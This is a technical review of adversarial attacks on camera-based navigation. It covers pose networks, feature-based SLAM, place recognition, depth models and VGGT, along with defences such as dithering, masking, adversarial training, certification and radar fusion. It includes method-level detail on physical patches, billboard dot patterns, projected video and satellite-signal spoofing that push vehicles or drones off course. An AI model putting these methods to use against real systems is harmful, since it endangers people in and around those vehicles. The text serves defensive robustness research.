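Suppose a camera moves straight ahead in steps of 1 m and each estimate contains a heading error of 0.05 degrees, always to the left. After 100 steps the estimated heading is wrong by 5 degrees. The sideways displacement is roughly

s · ε · n(n + 1)/2,

where s is the step length, ε the error per step in radians and n the number of steps. With ε = 0.00087 this gives about 4.4 m, more than the width of a typical lane. After 200 steps it is about 17.5 m, because doubling the distance roughly quadruples the displacement. If the errors had the same size but random directions, the typical displacement after 100 steps would be only about 0.5 m.

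The consistency of the errors can therefore matter more than their size. Researchers report two measures that reflect this differently. Relative pose error compares the estimated and true motion over a short interval, while absolute trajectory error compares positions along the whole route.

### Attacks on a pose network

Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, attacked SC-Depth, which trains a depth network and a pose network together on video. Using projected gradient descent on two KITTI sequences, they tried to make the pose network report turns in the opposite direction, backward motion, or the complete inverse of the true movement. The table gives the relative pose error as a multiple of the error on clean images, with each colour value changed by at most 4 out of 255.

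| Target | Translation, sequence 09 | Rotation, sequence 09 | Translation, sequence 10 | Rotation, sequence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite turn | 4.83 | 18.46 | 5.75 | 17.83 |
| Backward motion | 2.16 | 3.65 | 2.30 | 3.16 |
| Inverse movement | 1.51 | 8.35 | 3.07 | 7.75 |

Attacks that reversed turns did the most damage. If such an attack fully succeeds at a 90-degree left bend, the estimated route bends right and the heading ends up 180 degrees wrong. Even when pixel values changed by at most 1 out of 255, the estimated route contained false loops. Attacking rotation also spoiled the translation estimate and vice versa, so the network evidently does not compute the two independently.

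An untargeted attack was weaker, multiplying the errors by 2.5 to 3.3, although it changed the images four times as much (by up to 16 out of 255). It maximised the networks' training loss, which mostly measures how badly one frame reconstructs another and does not reward errors that point the same way from frame to frame.

The pose and depth networks were trained together, but attacks on one hardly affected the other. Perturbed images that reversed the estimated turns raised the depth error by 3%, and those that flipped the depth map raised the pose errors by at most 4%. Chawla and colleagues conclude that an attacker's access to one network does not endanger the other. However, they tested only perturbations made for a single network, and an attacker with access to both could optimise a perturbation against both.

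The targeted perturbations also increased drift on two other pose networks, one of them a transformer, but the routes kept their overall shape. The untargeted perturbations did not transfer.

### A patch optimised over a whole trajectory

A printed patch stays in view for many frames, so an attacker can optimise it for the accumulated error. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, looked for the patch that maximises

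‖ q(∏ VO(Iₜ, Iₜ₊₁)) − q(∏ δₜ) ‖.

VO is the odometry network's estimate of the motion between two frames that contain the patch, δₜ is the true motion, ∏ chains the motions, and q takes the final position from the result. The optimisation objective summed this error over every shorter stretch that began at the start of the route. A second version averaged the error over stretches that began at any point, and worked better on routes not used in the optimisation.

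Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, a learned system that estimates motion from one camera. They gave it the true length of each step, which a single camera cannot determine, so the attack could not exploit errors in scale. In a simulated city, they placed a 30 m square patch on a building and flew a virtual drone towards it. The patch covered 22% of the image on average.

They also recorded a real drone in an indoor arena with a motion-capture system. They inserted the patch into the recorded frames by computer instead of printing it. It covered 9% of the image and would have measured 1.92 × 1.24 m if printed. The table gives the final position error as a percentage of the distance travelled. The figures without an attack are calculated from the ratios they report.

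| Test | Distance | No attack | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, a separate patch for each route | 10 m | 26% | 103% |
| Simulated, one patch for all routes | 10 m | 26% | 80% |
| Simulated, new starting positions | 10 m | 26% | 61% |
| Simulated, drone steered by its own estimates | 45 m | 63% | 71% |
| Real frames, a separate patch for each route | 1.56 m | 15% | 34% |
| Real frames, one patch for all routes | 1.56 m | 15% | 22% |
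| Real frames, new starting positions | 1.56 m | 15% | 19% |

Random patches, and the adversarial patch with its pixels shuffled, slightly reduced the error, so the attack increases error because of the pattern's structure. The increase also depends on the patch's size. At new starting positions in the simulated city, a patch covering 7.5% of the image raised the error only from 26% to 31%.

The test with steering is the closest to a real attack and gives the weakest result. Without any attack, the drone was already about 28 m off after 45 m, and the patch added less than 4 m. On the real frames with new starting positions, the patch added about 7 cm over 1.56 m. The training and test routes used the same scene with the patch in the same place, so "new" refers only to where the drone started.

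### False matches in feature-based systems

ORB-SLAM3's feature matching has no network weights to attack, but an attacker can still put misleading features in the camera's view. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, used a pattern of black and white dots. The FAST corner detector, which supplies ORB features, looks for pixels much darker or brighter than their surroundings, so it readily picks the dots. Because the dots all look alike, the matching step pairs dots in one frame with the wrong dots in the next.

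The attack hides this pattern in an advertisement. One network blends the dots into a poster while preserving the poster's larger shapes, and another adjusts the result to fit video of the intended location. The patches stood on billboards beside the road. The attacker needs hardware similar to the victim's and must know which SLAM system the victim uses, but does not need to know the system's internal details.

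Chen and colleagues drove a BMW X3 with a camera along routes of 20 to 80 m and measured the true position with a precise satellite receiver. The table gives ORB-SLAM3's root mean square position error in metres under different conditions.

| Condition | No patch | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2.59 | 9.40 |
| Light rain | 10.82 | 14.20 |
| Heavy rain | 9.10 | Tracking lost |
| Fewer than 5 moving objects | 3.26 | 16.06 |
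| More than 10 moving objects | 13.20 | 14.05 |

In sunshine the patches more than tripled the error, but light rain alone increased it slightly more. With many moving objects present, the patches added less than a metre. The main rural test has a similar problem with its baseline, because ORB-SLAM3 was barely usable before the attack, with an error of 13.92 m on a route no longer than 80 m. The patches raised that error to 25.40 m.

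The error rose by 82% in that rural test and by 75% in a warehouse. These surroundings have few other features, so the system relies more on those in the patch. Patches that were not adjusted to local video had only a slight effect, and this comparison partly controls for the effect of simply adding a poster. Patches beside the vehicle worked better than those ahead of it, because roadside features move faster across the image.

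In a corridor, a small robot's position error rose from 1.52 m to 7.02 m. The estimated position barely changed while the robot moved, as one would expect if the system kept matching repeated dots as though they had not shifted.

Other SLAM systems use a neural network to find features and conventional software for the rest. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM, which combines the GCNv2 feature network with the later stages of ORB-SLAM2. They computed the perturbations on an unrelated image classifier and tested them on the TUM dataset of indoor recordings. The next table shows results for a one-step attack with a bound of 0.10, five times the largest bound in Wong and colleagues' depth attacks.

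| TUM recording | Trajectory error, clean → attacked (m) | Untracked frames, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 → 0.39 | 0% → 75.8% |
| fr1_floor | 0.33 → 0.47 | 14.0% → 26.8% |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0% → 0% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| fr1_room | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0% → 38.5% |

Gkeka and colleagues scored each untracked frame, one for which the system gives no position, as if the camera had stayed at its last known position. The trajectory error can therefore look modest even when tracking has failed for three quarters of a recording. Tracking was much more robust on the desk recordings, which have small camera movements and many objects in view. On fr1_room, attacking only 39% of the frames, chosen because the previous frame had taken unusually long to process, caused almost the same error as attacking all of them.

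Since the perturbation came from a classifier, some of the damage may be due to the strength of the noise rather than its design. Lost tracking is also easier to handle than a wrong position, because the system can detect it and stop the robot.

### When the system recognises the wrong place

Visual place recognition compares the current image with stored images and returns the location of the most similar one. A false match can do more damage than a bad frame, because it changes parts of the map that were correct.

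Suppose a robot drives 40 m along a corridor, and its odometry correctly reports four steps of 10 m. A false match then links the end of the corridor to the start. With equal confidence in all five measurements, the system chooses the step length d that minimises

4(d − 10)² + (4d)².

The answer is d = 2 m, so the 40 m corridor shrinks to 8 m on the map. Practical systems test a proposed loop more carefully before accepting it, for example by checking whether the matched points have a consistent geometry. Two copies of the same poster can pass this test because they look alike and have the same shape. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack in which a simple, highly textured patch was enough to create false loop closures in ORB-SLAM.

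Malone and colleagues investigated how accurate an attack detector would have to be to help. They divided a robot's recorded route into zones and gave the robot two speeds. In each zone, an attack occurred with a probability of 10% at the safer speed and 70% at the other, but the robot did not know which speed was safer. After detecting enough attacks, it tried both speeds and kept the one with fewer alarms. It also ignored position estimates from images that the detector flagged.

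A detector that caught 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of clean images cut the average position error along the route by about half. It helps despite these errors because it would raise an alarm on 60% of images at the wrong speed (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) but on only 30% at the safer speed, so a short trial usually identifies the better speed.

The experiment simulated its detectors with random numbers at chosen error rates, and its attacks altered the image features directly. A real detector that misses a poster in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so averaging over many frames helps less. Much of the benefit depends on the robot being able to switch to a safer speed.

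### Reconstruction from many views

Newer models replace most of this pipeline with one network. VGGT predicts depth maps, camera poses and a 3D point cloud together from a set of images. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo et al., August 2026) describes an attack on it.

Optimising a perturbation separately for every new scene is slow, and a single fixed pattern worked poorly against VGGT in their tests. They therefore trained a second network to produce the perturbations. It receives all the views, exchanges information between them through attention, and outputs a bounded change for each image in one pass. During training, the program fed the altered images to VGGT and adjusted the generator to minimise

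(1/|P|) Σ ‖p‖

over the predicted points p in the cloud P. This pulls every point towards the origin. A separate penalty limits visible changes to the images. Training used VGGT's gradients and took about 20 days on one graphics card, but the finished generator needs no further optimisation for a new scene.

Song and colleagues report a large loss of accuracy. Their training objective, which is to reduce the average distance from the origin, would not guarantee this by itself, because shrinking the whole scene evenly also reduces that distance, and rescaling removes the error. Damage to the scene's shape or to the camera poses is therefore more informative than shrinkage.

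*AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacks related models that turn a few photographs into 3D Gaussians, the soft coloured ellipsoids introduced earlier. It first uses the models' gradients, then develops two attacks that need only inputs and outputs. To reduce the number of queries, these attacks divide each image into blocks and change only the coarse brightness variations within each block. If a block has 8 × 8 pixels and the attack changes only the 2 × 2 coarsest components, it searches over four numbers per colour instead of 64.

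Perturbations made for one of these models had little effect on another. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' image encoders and training data. They optimised the perturbations to degrade rendered images, so their attack is weaker evidence about navigation, where the positions of surfaces and cameras matter more than how the scene looks.

### Fog, rain and video faults

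Bad weather can cause the same failures without an attacker. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents a tool that adds simulated weather, dirty lenses, video compression and dropped frames to existing recordings. The tool specifies weather in physical units, such as visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour. Despite its name, it does not search for deceptive patterns.

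Fog reduces the contrast of a surface at distance d by a factor of about

e^(−3.9 d/V),

where V is the visibility. At a visibility of 50 m, a surface 10 m away keeps 46% of its contrast and one 25 m away keeps 14%. Distant features therefore disappear first. These are especially useful for estimating rotation, because they barely shift when the camera moves forward.

Hefny and colleagues tested seven SLAM systems on three datasets. ORB features remained trackable in rain of 50 mm per hour but failed completely at 200 mm per hour. Their tool can also search for the point of failure by repeatedly halving the range between a condition the system handles and one it does not. For ORB-SLAM3 in simulated fog at night, a 3 m change in visibility increased the trajectory error about 93-fold, a sharp threshold that tests at a few fixed levels could easily miss.

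A system's performance in fog does not show how easily a false pattern could mislead it in clear weather. Attack studies still need weather tests as a baseline, as Chen and colleagues' rain results show.

### Errors that survive the corrections

RANSAC removes wrong matches that are inconsistent with each other. If a patch adds 120 matches that all imply the same wrong motion, RANSAC still selects the correct motion in a scene with 300 correct matches, but it selects the wrong one in a bare corridor with only 60. A moving picture can produce such consistent matches, because a picture that slides 10 cm to the left looks the same as a flat surface seen from a camera that moved 10 cm to the right.

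Two projects use this idea. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori moved the content of a patch in a fixed direction and caused serious deviations in simulated feature-based odometry. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues projected video to mislead drones that use ORB-SLAM3.

Inertial sensors provide an independent check because they measure rotation rate and acceleration without using camera images. At ten frames per second, the heading error in the drift example equals a false rotation of 0.5 degrees per second, which an ordinary gyroscope can detect. False translation is harder to detect because an accelerometer responds to changes in speed, and a small offset in its readings grows into a large position error. An offset of 0.05 m/s² produces an error of 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 90 m after a minute. An attacker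 who added a false acceleration of only 0.02 m/s² would stay below that offset and still shift the position estimate by 36 m in a minute. The attack would have to stay in view for that whole minute, which a roadside poster cannot do but a projector that follows a drone might.

Loop closure can correct a distorted estimate of the route once the camera returns to a known place. Until then the vehicle steers using the wrong position, and a car on a one-way trip may never return. Loop closure also cannot detect a uniform error in scale, because a shrunken copy of a closed route is still closed. Wheel sensors or a stereo pair could detect this error.

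A system that combines several sensors can still accept a false reading from one of them. Synced (2021) describes FusionRipper, an attack that sends false satellite-positioning signals to a self-driving car and waits for moments when they can take over the fused position estimate. In tests on recorded drives and in simulation, it pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of cases and into an oncoming lane in 91.3%, without interfering with the camera.

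## Defences within the depth model

A depth system can gain some resistance to attacks without a second camera or other sensor. Its developers can clean the image before it reaches the network, hide pixels the network does not need, or train the network on attacked images. All three methods weaken attacks optimised on an undefended network. However, an attacker who learns of the defence can optimise against the whole system, so a defence also has to withstand these adaptive attacks.

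Weak adaptive attacks make a defence look better than it is, but two comparisons can sometimes reveal them. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack should cause at least as much error as the ordinary one. An attack computed with the defended network's own weights should also cause at least as much error as one transferred from another network. If either causes less error, the search has probably missed stronger attacks.

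### Cleaning the image

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The 9 × 9 pixel blur in *Dithering Defense* shrinks pixel changes with random signs to about an eighth of their size and leaves a plain wall unchanged. It also softens real edges, including the line where an object meets the floor. JPEG compression rounds away fine brightness variations within small blocks. Another method adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. Adding more noise masks the perturbation better but also hides more of the scene.

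Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels and passes the rounding errors on to neighbouring pixels. If the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, a pixel of brightness 0.6 becomes 0.5 and leaves an error of 0.1. The standard Floyd–Steinberg method adds 7/16 of that error to the pixel on the right and spreads the rest over three pixels in the row below. If the pixel on the right was 0.7, it becomes 0.744 and also rounds to 0.5.

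If an attacker adds 0.012 to both pixels, the first still rounds to 0.5, but the second reaches 0.761 and rounds to 1. Rounding removes the attacker's change at one pixel and enlarges it about fortyfold at the other, which scrambles the fine pattern the attack depends on.

The table gives the root mean square depth error in metres for a small DINOv2 encoder on indoor scenes. No attack changed any colour value by more than 3/255. The SIA attack averages gradients over many randomly altered copies of the image so that its perturbation survives processing. The last column gives the worst result from versions of SIA that account for dithering.

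| Cleaning method | No attack | PGD | SIA | Adaptive SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | – |
| JPEG | 0.57 | 1.41 | 3.62 | – |
| Blur | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Diffusion, low noise | 0.58 | 1.42 | 3.66 | – |
| Diffusion, high noise | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | – |
| Dithering, 5 levels | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.96 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

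JPEG compression barely reduced accuracy on clean images, but it gave little protection against SIA. Three-level dithering raised the error on clean images by 7%, dithering followed by blur raised it by 24%, and high-noise diffusion raised it by 44%. Passing the rounding errors on to neighbouring pixels, as dithering does, also matters, because rounding each colour to three levels without this step gave an error of 0.74 m on clean images.

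An attacker cannot compute a useful gradient through dithering, because a tiny change in a pixel usually does not change its rounded value. The adaptive attack therefore dithers the image but computes the gradient as though the rounding had not happened. This raised the error from 0.87 m to 0.96 m for three-level dithering alone.

With blur added, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 0.79 m against 0.80 m, when it should do at least as well. When the attacker dithered the image at every step, the attack also nearly stopped working on an undefended classifier, whose accuracy rose from 0.39% to 91.61%. As the paper describes it, the adaptive attack simulates the dithering but not the blur, even though gradients can be computed exactly through a blur. The combination of dithering and blur, which looks strongest, was therefore tested against the least suitable attack.

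These tests involve only faint changes to the whole image. A printed patch is harder to defend against, because its designer has favoured strong colours and smooth areas that remain visible on camera. A patch 62 pixels wide would keep most of its large shapes after a 9-pixel blur, and dithering roughly preserves the average colour of each small area. Input cleaning should therefore help much less against patches than against pixel noise.

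### Masking pixels the network can do without

Hu and Okatani found that attacks work mostly through pixels a depth network does not need. In their defence, a second network predicts a mask of the pixels that matter, and the depth network receives only those. This masking network has to work from the attacked image, which is a weakness. A one-step attack that did not target the masking network still disrupted it. With a bound of 0.05, the error was 0.696 m when the mask came from the clean image and 0.813 m when it came from the attacked one.

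They therefore trained the masking network on attacked images and left the depth network unchanged. They perturbed about half of the training images, using up to ten attack steps and a random bound between 0.01 and 0.3. For comparison, they trained a depth network directly on attacked images. The table gives the root mean square error in metres on NYU-v2 for ten-step attacks.

| System | No attack | Bound 0.05 | Bound 0.1 | Bound 0.2 |
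|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original depth network | 0.555 | 1.465 | 1.792 | 2.107 |
| Depth network trained on attacked images | 0.682 | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.798 |
| Original network with hardened mask | 0.615 | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.703 |

The hardened mask lowered clean accuracy by 11% and appears to remove most of the attack's effect. But every attack in the table was designed only against the original depth network. This also explains why, in the second row, the retrained network did slightly better on images attacked with a bound of 0.05 or 0.1 than on clean ones.

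Hu and Okatani tried an adaptive attack on the version with an ordinary mask. The error rose to 1.052 m at a bound of 0.05, nearly the same as the 1.055 m for a network with no defence. They limited their claim to attackers who do not know about the mask, and did not repeat the adaptive test on the hardened version. The evidence therefore supports masking more as an explanation of how the attacks work than as a defence.

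Such a mask is also poorly suited to localised attacks, because it keeps the regions that most influence depth, which are where an attacker wants to put a patch. A defence against patches would have to find the suspicious area and fill it in, which also removes real information. If the patch covers a third of a pedestrian, the replacement is a guess at what the patch hid. Either approach adds computation to every frame, and a small drone or robot may lack the computing power for a second network.

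### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the depth network itself. In its usual form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

E[ max over v in S of loss(f_θ(x + v), d) ].

Here x is a training image, d its true depth, v a perturbation, and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use. E is the average over the training images. The maximisation inside the brackets is a search for a damaging input, and the minimisation outside them is ordinary training.

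In each training step, the program first holds the current weights fixed and takes several gradient steps on the image to make the prediction worse. It then holds the attacked image fixed and updates the weights to move the prediction back towards the true depth. The next search has to find a new weakness in the updated network. Ten search steps per image add roughly ten passes through the network, which is why this training needs so much computation.

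The choice of S, the set of allowed changes, matters as much as the number of steps. Training against changes of at most 0.1 in every colour value prepares a network for faint noise across an object. A sticker changes few pixels, but it can exceed that limit by turning a white pixel black.

The formula also needs the true depth d, which self-supervised networks such as Monodepth2 do not have during training. One substitute is the original network's prediction for the clean image. This keeps the prediction steady, but the new network also learns the original's mistakes. Another option is contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to produce similar features for clean and attacked copies of an image, though these features may not be useful for estimating depth.

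### Two views in place of measured depth

In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) took the training signal from a second view of the scene. They treated a photograph of a car as a flat board with the car's real width and height, simulated placing it 5 to 10 m away, turned it by up to 30 degrees, and pasted it into both images of a KITTI stereo pair. They used the known geometry of the two cameras to work out where the board would appear in each image.

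The program then attacks the board in one image only. Call the clean target view Iₜ, its attacked copy Iₜ′ and the clean second view Iₛ. The depth network D receives the attacked copy, and training minimises

difference(Iₜ, warp(Iₛ, D(Iₜ′))).

The warp uses the predicted depth to reconstruct the target view from pixels in the second view. The second view and the target image used for comparison are both clean, so the perturbation can cause an error only by changing the predicted depth.

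Suppose the board is 7 m away and the attack makes the network predict 13 m. With KITTI's camera spacing and a focal length of 720 pixels, the correct disparity is 55.5 pixels, but the network's prediction implies 29.9. The program therefore fetches pixels about 26 columns from the correct ones, and the rebuilt car looks distorted. Reducing that distortion pushes the prediction back towards 7 m. On a plain door panel, the wrong pixel may have nearly the right colour, so the signal comes mostly from edges and texture.

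To imitate stickers, the inner search limits how many pixels change and leaves the size of each change free. An exact count has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth version,

count ≈ Σ ½ [tanh(b/γ) + 1],

where b is the change before clipping to the allowed range and γ controls how sharply the count rises from 0 to 1. Once a pixel counts as changed, changing it further costs almost nothing. The search therefore tends to alter a pixel strongly or leave it alone. The attacker's goal is always to make the object look farther away.

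Fine-tuning an existing network took about 10 hours on one graphics card. The next table gives the average change in predicted depth, in metres, for a car placed 5 to 30 m away in 100 street scenes. The researchers computed new attacks for each hardened network.

| Attack on the car | Monodepth2, original | Monodepth2, trained with two views | Monodepth2, trained on its own predictions | Depth Hints, original | Depth Hints, trained with two views |
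|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.19 | 0.27 |
| A third of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 6.03 | 0.48 |
| All pixels, by up to 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 6.44 | 1.27 |
| All pixels, by up to 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 18.37 | 3.09 |
| Patch on a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The training used only the attack in the first row, so the improvement in the other rows is encouraging. On clean KITTI images, Monodepth2's mean absolute error rose from 2.125 m to 2.16 m and its root mean square error by 4%. For Depth Hints, both errors rose by about 5%. Training Monodepth2 from scratch, which took about 70 hours, made it more robust but raised the mean absolute error to 2.468 m.

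In Cheng and colleagues' results, contrastive training with the same attack raised Monodepth2's error on the patch from 2.71 m to 6.40 m. This contradicts their claim that every hardened model beat the original against every attack. The training also raised the model's mean absolute error on clean images by more than 1 m. Their introduction compares the 0.25 m with 1.18 m for training on the network's own predictions, but the 1.18 m comes from a network trained on a different kind of perturbation, and the fair comparison is with 0.94 m.

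Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) extended these experiments in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*. Replacing the network's own predictions with measured depth lowered the error only from 0.94 m to 0.75 m, which did not close the gap between the two training methods. Pasting in the car mattered much more. When they instead perturbed whole street scenes during training, the error under the first attack was 0.82 m.

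Two-view training also reduced ManyDepth's error under the first attack from 2.68 m to 0.30 m. In indoor scenes, it reduced Monodepth2's error from 3.87 m to 0.16 m.

### Objects and attacks outside the training set

The 0.25 m figure is for the black BMW that the program pasted into the training images. The hardened Monodepth2 did worse on four objects that were not used in its training.

| Object | Original (m) | Hardened (m) | Share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 after hardening |
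|---|---|---|---|
| Black BMW, used in training | 6.08 | 0.25 | 98.8% |
| Blue Toyota | 4.26 | 0.65 | 90.5% |
| White Subaru | 4.26 | 1.41 | 77.6% |
| Grey Volvo | 6.38 | 1.57 | 88.9% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 | 1.62 | 54.0% |

The defence still removed between 64% and 85% of the error on these objects, but on the barrier, the depth estimates for nearly half of the pixels were still wrong by more than a quarter. Training with many kinds of vehicle and obstacle might narrow the gap, and the pasting method makes that easy to try.

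The attacks were adaptive in the basic sense that the attacker had the hardened network's weights, but the search may still have been too weak. Perturbations made for the network trained on its own predictions caused an error of 0.29 m on the two-view network, while those made for the two-view network itself caused 0.25 m. The difference is only 4 cm and could be chance.

The other, clearer sign is that APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and usually finds stronger attacks, caused a smaller error than the simpler attack with the same bound of 0.1 (0.93 m compared with 1.53 m). Cheng and colleagues used ten steps for the simpler attack, whereas Wong and colleagues used 500 in their attacks on depth networks. A longer search, or one designed to make the car look nearer, could raise these errors, so the reported values are best read as a lower bound on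 the damage an attacker could do.

For the road test, the researchers put the rust-like patch from their earlier work on a real car. The patch left a hole in the original Monodepth2's depth map but not in the hardened network's. They show this in example frames and a video but don't report an average error. Both networks processed the same scenes with the same patch, so the test did not include a patch optimised against the hardened network.

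On undefended Monodepth2, the patch in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* shifted a car's estimated depth more than twice as far as the older rust-like patch did. A network that resists the older patch could still fail against one that spreads its effect over the whole vehicle.

Cheng and colleagues also note that their method teaches a network to ignore optimised patterns, so a water drop on the lens may still cause errors. The same applies to a scratch or an added lens, and probably to the ordinary ladders and flags in *π-Jack*, which change the perspective cues around an object without any unusual pattern. In one test with a simulated laser beam, the error was 0.51 m before hardening and 0.49 m after.

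### Architecture and scale

Transformers tend to be more robust than convolutional networks to ordinary changes to an image. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit, such as JPEG compression, fog and altered contrast, to images from three datasets. For each image, they measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the encoder's features for all the edited versions. A radius of 0 means the edits did not change the features, and a larger radius means the features are less stable.

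In both pairs of similarly sized CLIP encoders, the transformer had a smaller radius than the convolutional network for every edit and dataset, including the indoor scenes of NYU-v2. But Liu and colleagues chose these edits to resemble everyday processing and did not optimise them to cause errors. In *Dithering Defense*, the depth error of DINOv2, which is also a transformer, grew almost twelvefold when no colour value changed by more than 0.012.

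A larger model is not by itself protected against attack. When Silva and colleagues attacked DINOv2's depth output, the larger encoder had a slightly higher error than the smaller one. *Dithering Defense* compares three model sizes, from 21 million to 300 million weights, at finding photographs of the same landmark. Without a defence, attacks reduced the retrieval score to below 1.6% for all three.

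With three-level dithering, the smallest encoder scored 72.0% under SIA and the largest scored 88.9%, about the same as the largest encoder's score on clean images. Larger encoders seem to tolerate the coarse colours better, so a defender using one can dither the image more aggressively. Depth estimation may not benefit in the same way, because it requires much more precise geometry than recognising a landmark.

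Depth models' vulnerability to physical attacks does not vary consistently with architecture either. The road patch in *Beware of Road Markings* and the four objects that Chen and colleagues made with an image generator both shifted the original Depth Anything's estimates less than Monodepth2's, although the comparison is rough because Depth Anything outputs relative depth.

Depth Anything builds on DINOv2, but the model most affected by the road patch apparently also used a DINOv2 encoder, so the transformer should not be credited for this difference. Training data may explain part of it, since Depth Anything was trained on a very large and varied collection of images, while Monodepth2 was trained on KITTI's street scenes. These tests cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the decoder or the output scale.

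### Guarantees for a predicted distance

Every test so far gives the worst error that a particular search found, whereas a certificate gives a limit that no attack of a stated kind can exceed. For a classifier, the certificate guarantees that no such attack changes the label. A predicted distance is a real number and nearly always changes a little under attack, so its certificate is an interval that the prediction stays within, such as 19 to 21.5 m.

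Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such an interval. The program makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value, and runs the depth network on each copy. It then uses the median prediction for each pixel. Let r be the size of an attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all colour values. Whatever the attacker does within that limit, the new median stays between two percentiles of the original predictions:

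Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If r is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The rule also works in reverse. Given an image that may already contain an attack, the interval limits what the median would have been without it.

The guarantee covers only very small attacks. With σ = 0.25, which is already heavy noise, and an image of 368,640 colour values, r = 0.125 allows an average change of about 0.0002 per value, a twentieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Wong and colleagues' weakest attack, with a bound of 0.002, can reach r = 1.2, where the interval spans practically the whole range of predictions.

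A patch is far beyond this range. If it spans 62 × 62 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5, r is about 54, more than 200 times σ. The interval can still be computed, but it is too wide to rule out any predicted depth.

The program estimates the percentiles from a limited number of noisy copies, so the interval for each pixel in a depth map has some chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence per pixel, a map with 122,880 pixels would contain about 123 invalid intervals on average if every interval had the full 0.1% chance of error. Achieving the same confidence for the whole map at once requires more copies or wider intervals. Even a valid interval guarantees only that the prediction is stable. If the smoothed network places a car at 30 m when it is at 20 m, the prediction can still be certified to stay close to 30 m.

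A certificate against patches must hold for any colours the attacker chooses within a limited area. Suppose the program makes 21 copies of the image, each showing a different part of the scene, and estimates a car's distance from each copy. If a patch of the stated size can appear in at most three copies, the attacker can alter at most three estimates. The median of the clean estimates is the 11th in sorted order, and the attacked median must lie between the 8th and the 14th.

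This guarantee does not depend on how strong the patch's colours are, but it is useful only if the 21 estimates agree. Depth networks rely on the road, the horizon and the point where the car touches the ground, and most of the copies would lack at least one of these cues.

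## Combining cameras with radar and LiDAR

Radar and LiDAR measure distance by sending out their own signals. A sticker on a car or a pattern on the road should therefore barely change their measurements, even when it adds many metres to a camera-based estimate. A vehicle with one of these sensors has the information it needs to correct the camera-based estimate, but its software may not use that information well. An attacker can also interfere with the radar or LiDAR itself.

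### Distance from an echo

If a LiDAR scanner's laser pulse takes time t to reach a surface and return, and c is the speed of light, the distance is

Z = ct/2.

An echo from 20 m away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds. The scanner repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a set of 3D positions.

Most automotive radars send a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has moved on, and the gap f_b between the two frequencies gives the distance:

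Z = c f_b/(2S),

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises. At 30 MHz per microsecond, a gap of 4 MHz means 20 m. Radar also measures relative speed, and it works in darkness and fog. However, it returns far fewer points than LiDAR and often measures height poorly, so the software has to work out which pixels each radar point belongs to. A mistake at this step gives a correct range to the wrong object.

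### Where the measurements meet

Early fusion combines the raw inputs or simple features, for example by adding radar range to an image as an extra channel. Mid-level fusion processes each sensor's data separately and then merges the features. Late fusion keeps each sensor's data separate until near the output and often combines finished estimates.

When each sensor supplies a finished distance and a standard deviation σ, a common way to combine them is to weight each distance by the inverse of its variance:

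Z = (Z_c/σ_c² + Z_r/σ_r²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_r²).

Suppose the camera estimate is 30 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the radar estimate is 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The radar gets nine times the weight of the camera, and the fused distance is 21 m. If the camera software wrongly reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the camera gets four times the weight of the radar, and the fused distance is 28 m. This estimate is worse but looks more certain, because its calculated standard deviation is 0.45 m instead of 0.95 m.

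A consistency check compares the two distances before merging them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests a measure that, apart from a small constant to prevent division by zero, is

e = |Z_c − Z_r| / (σ_c + σ_r).

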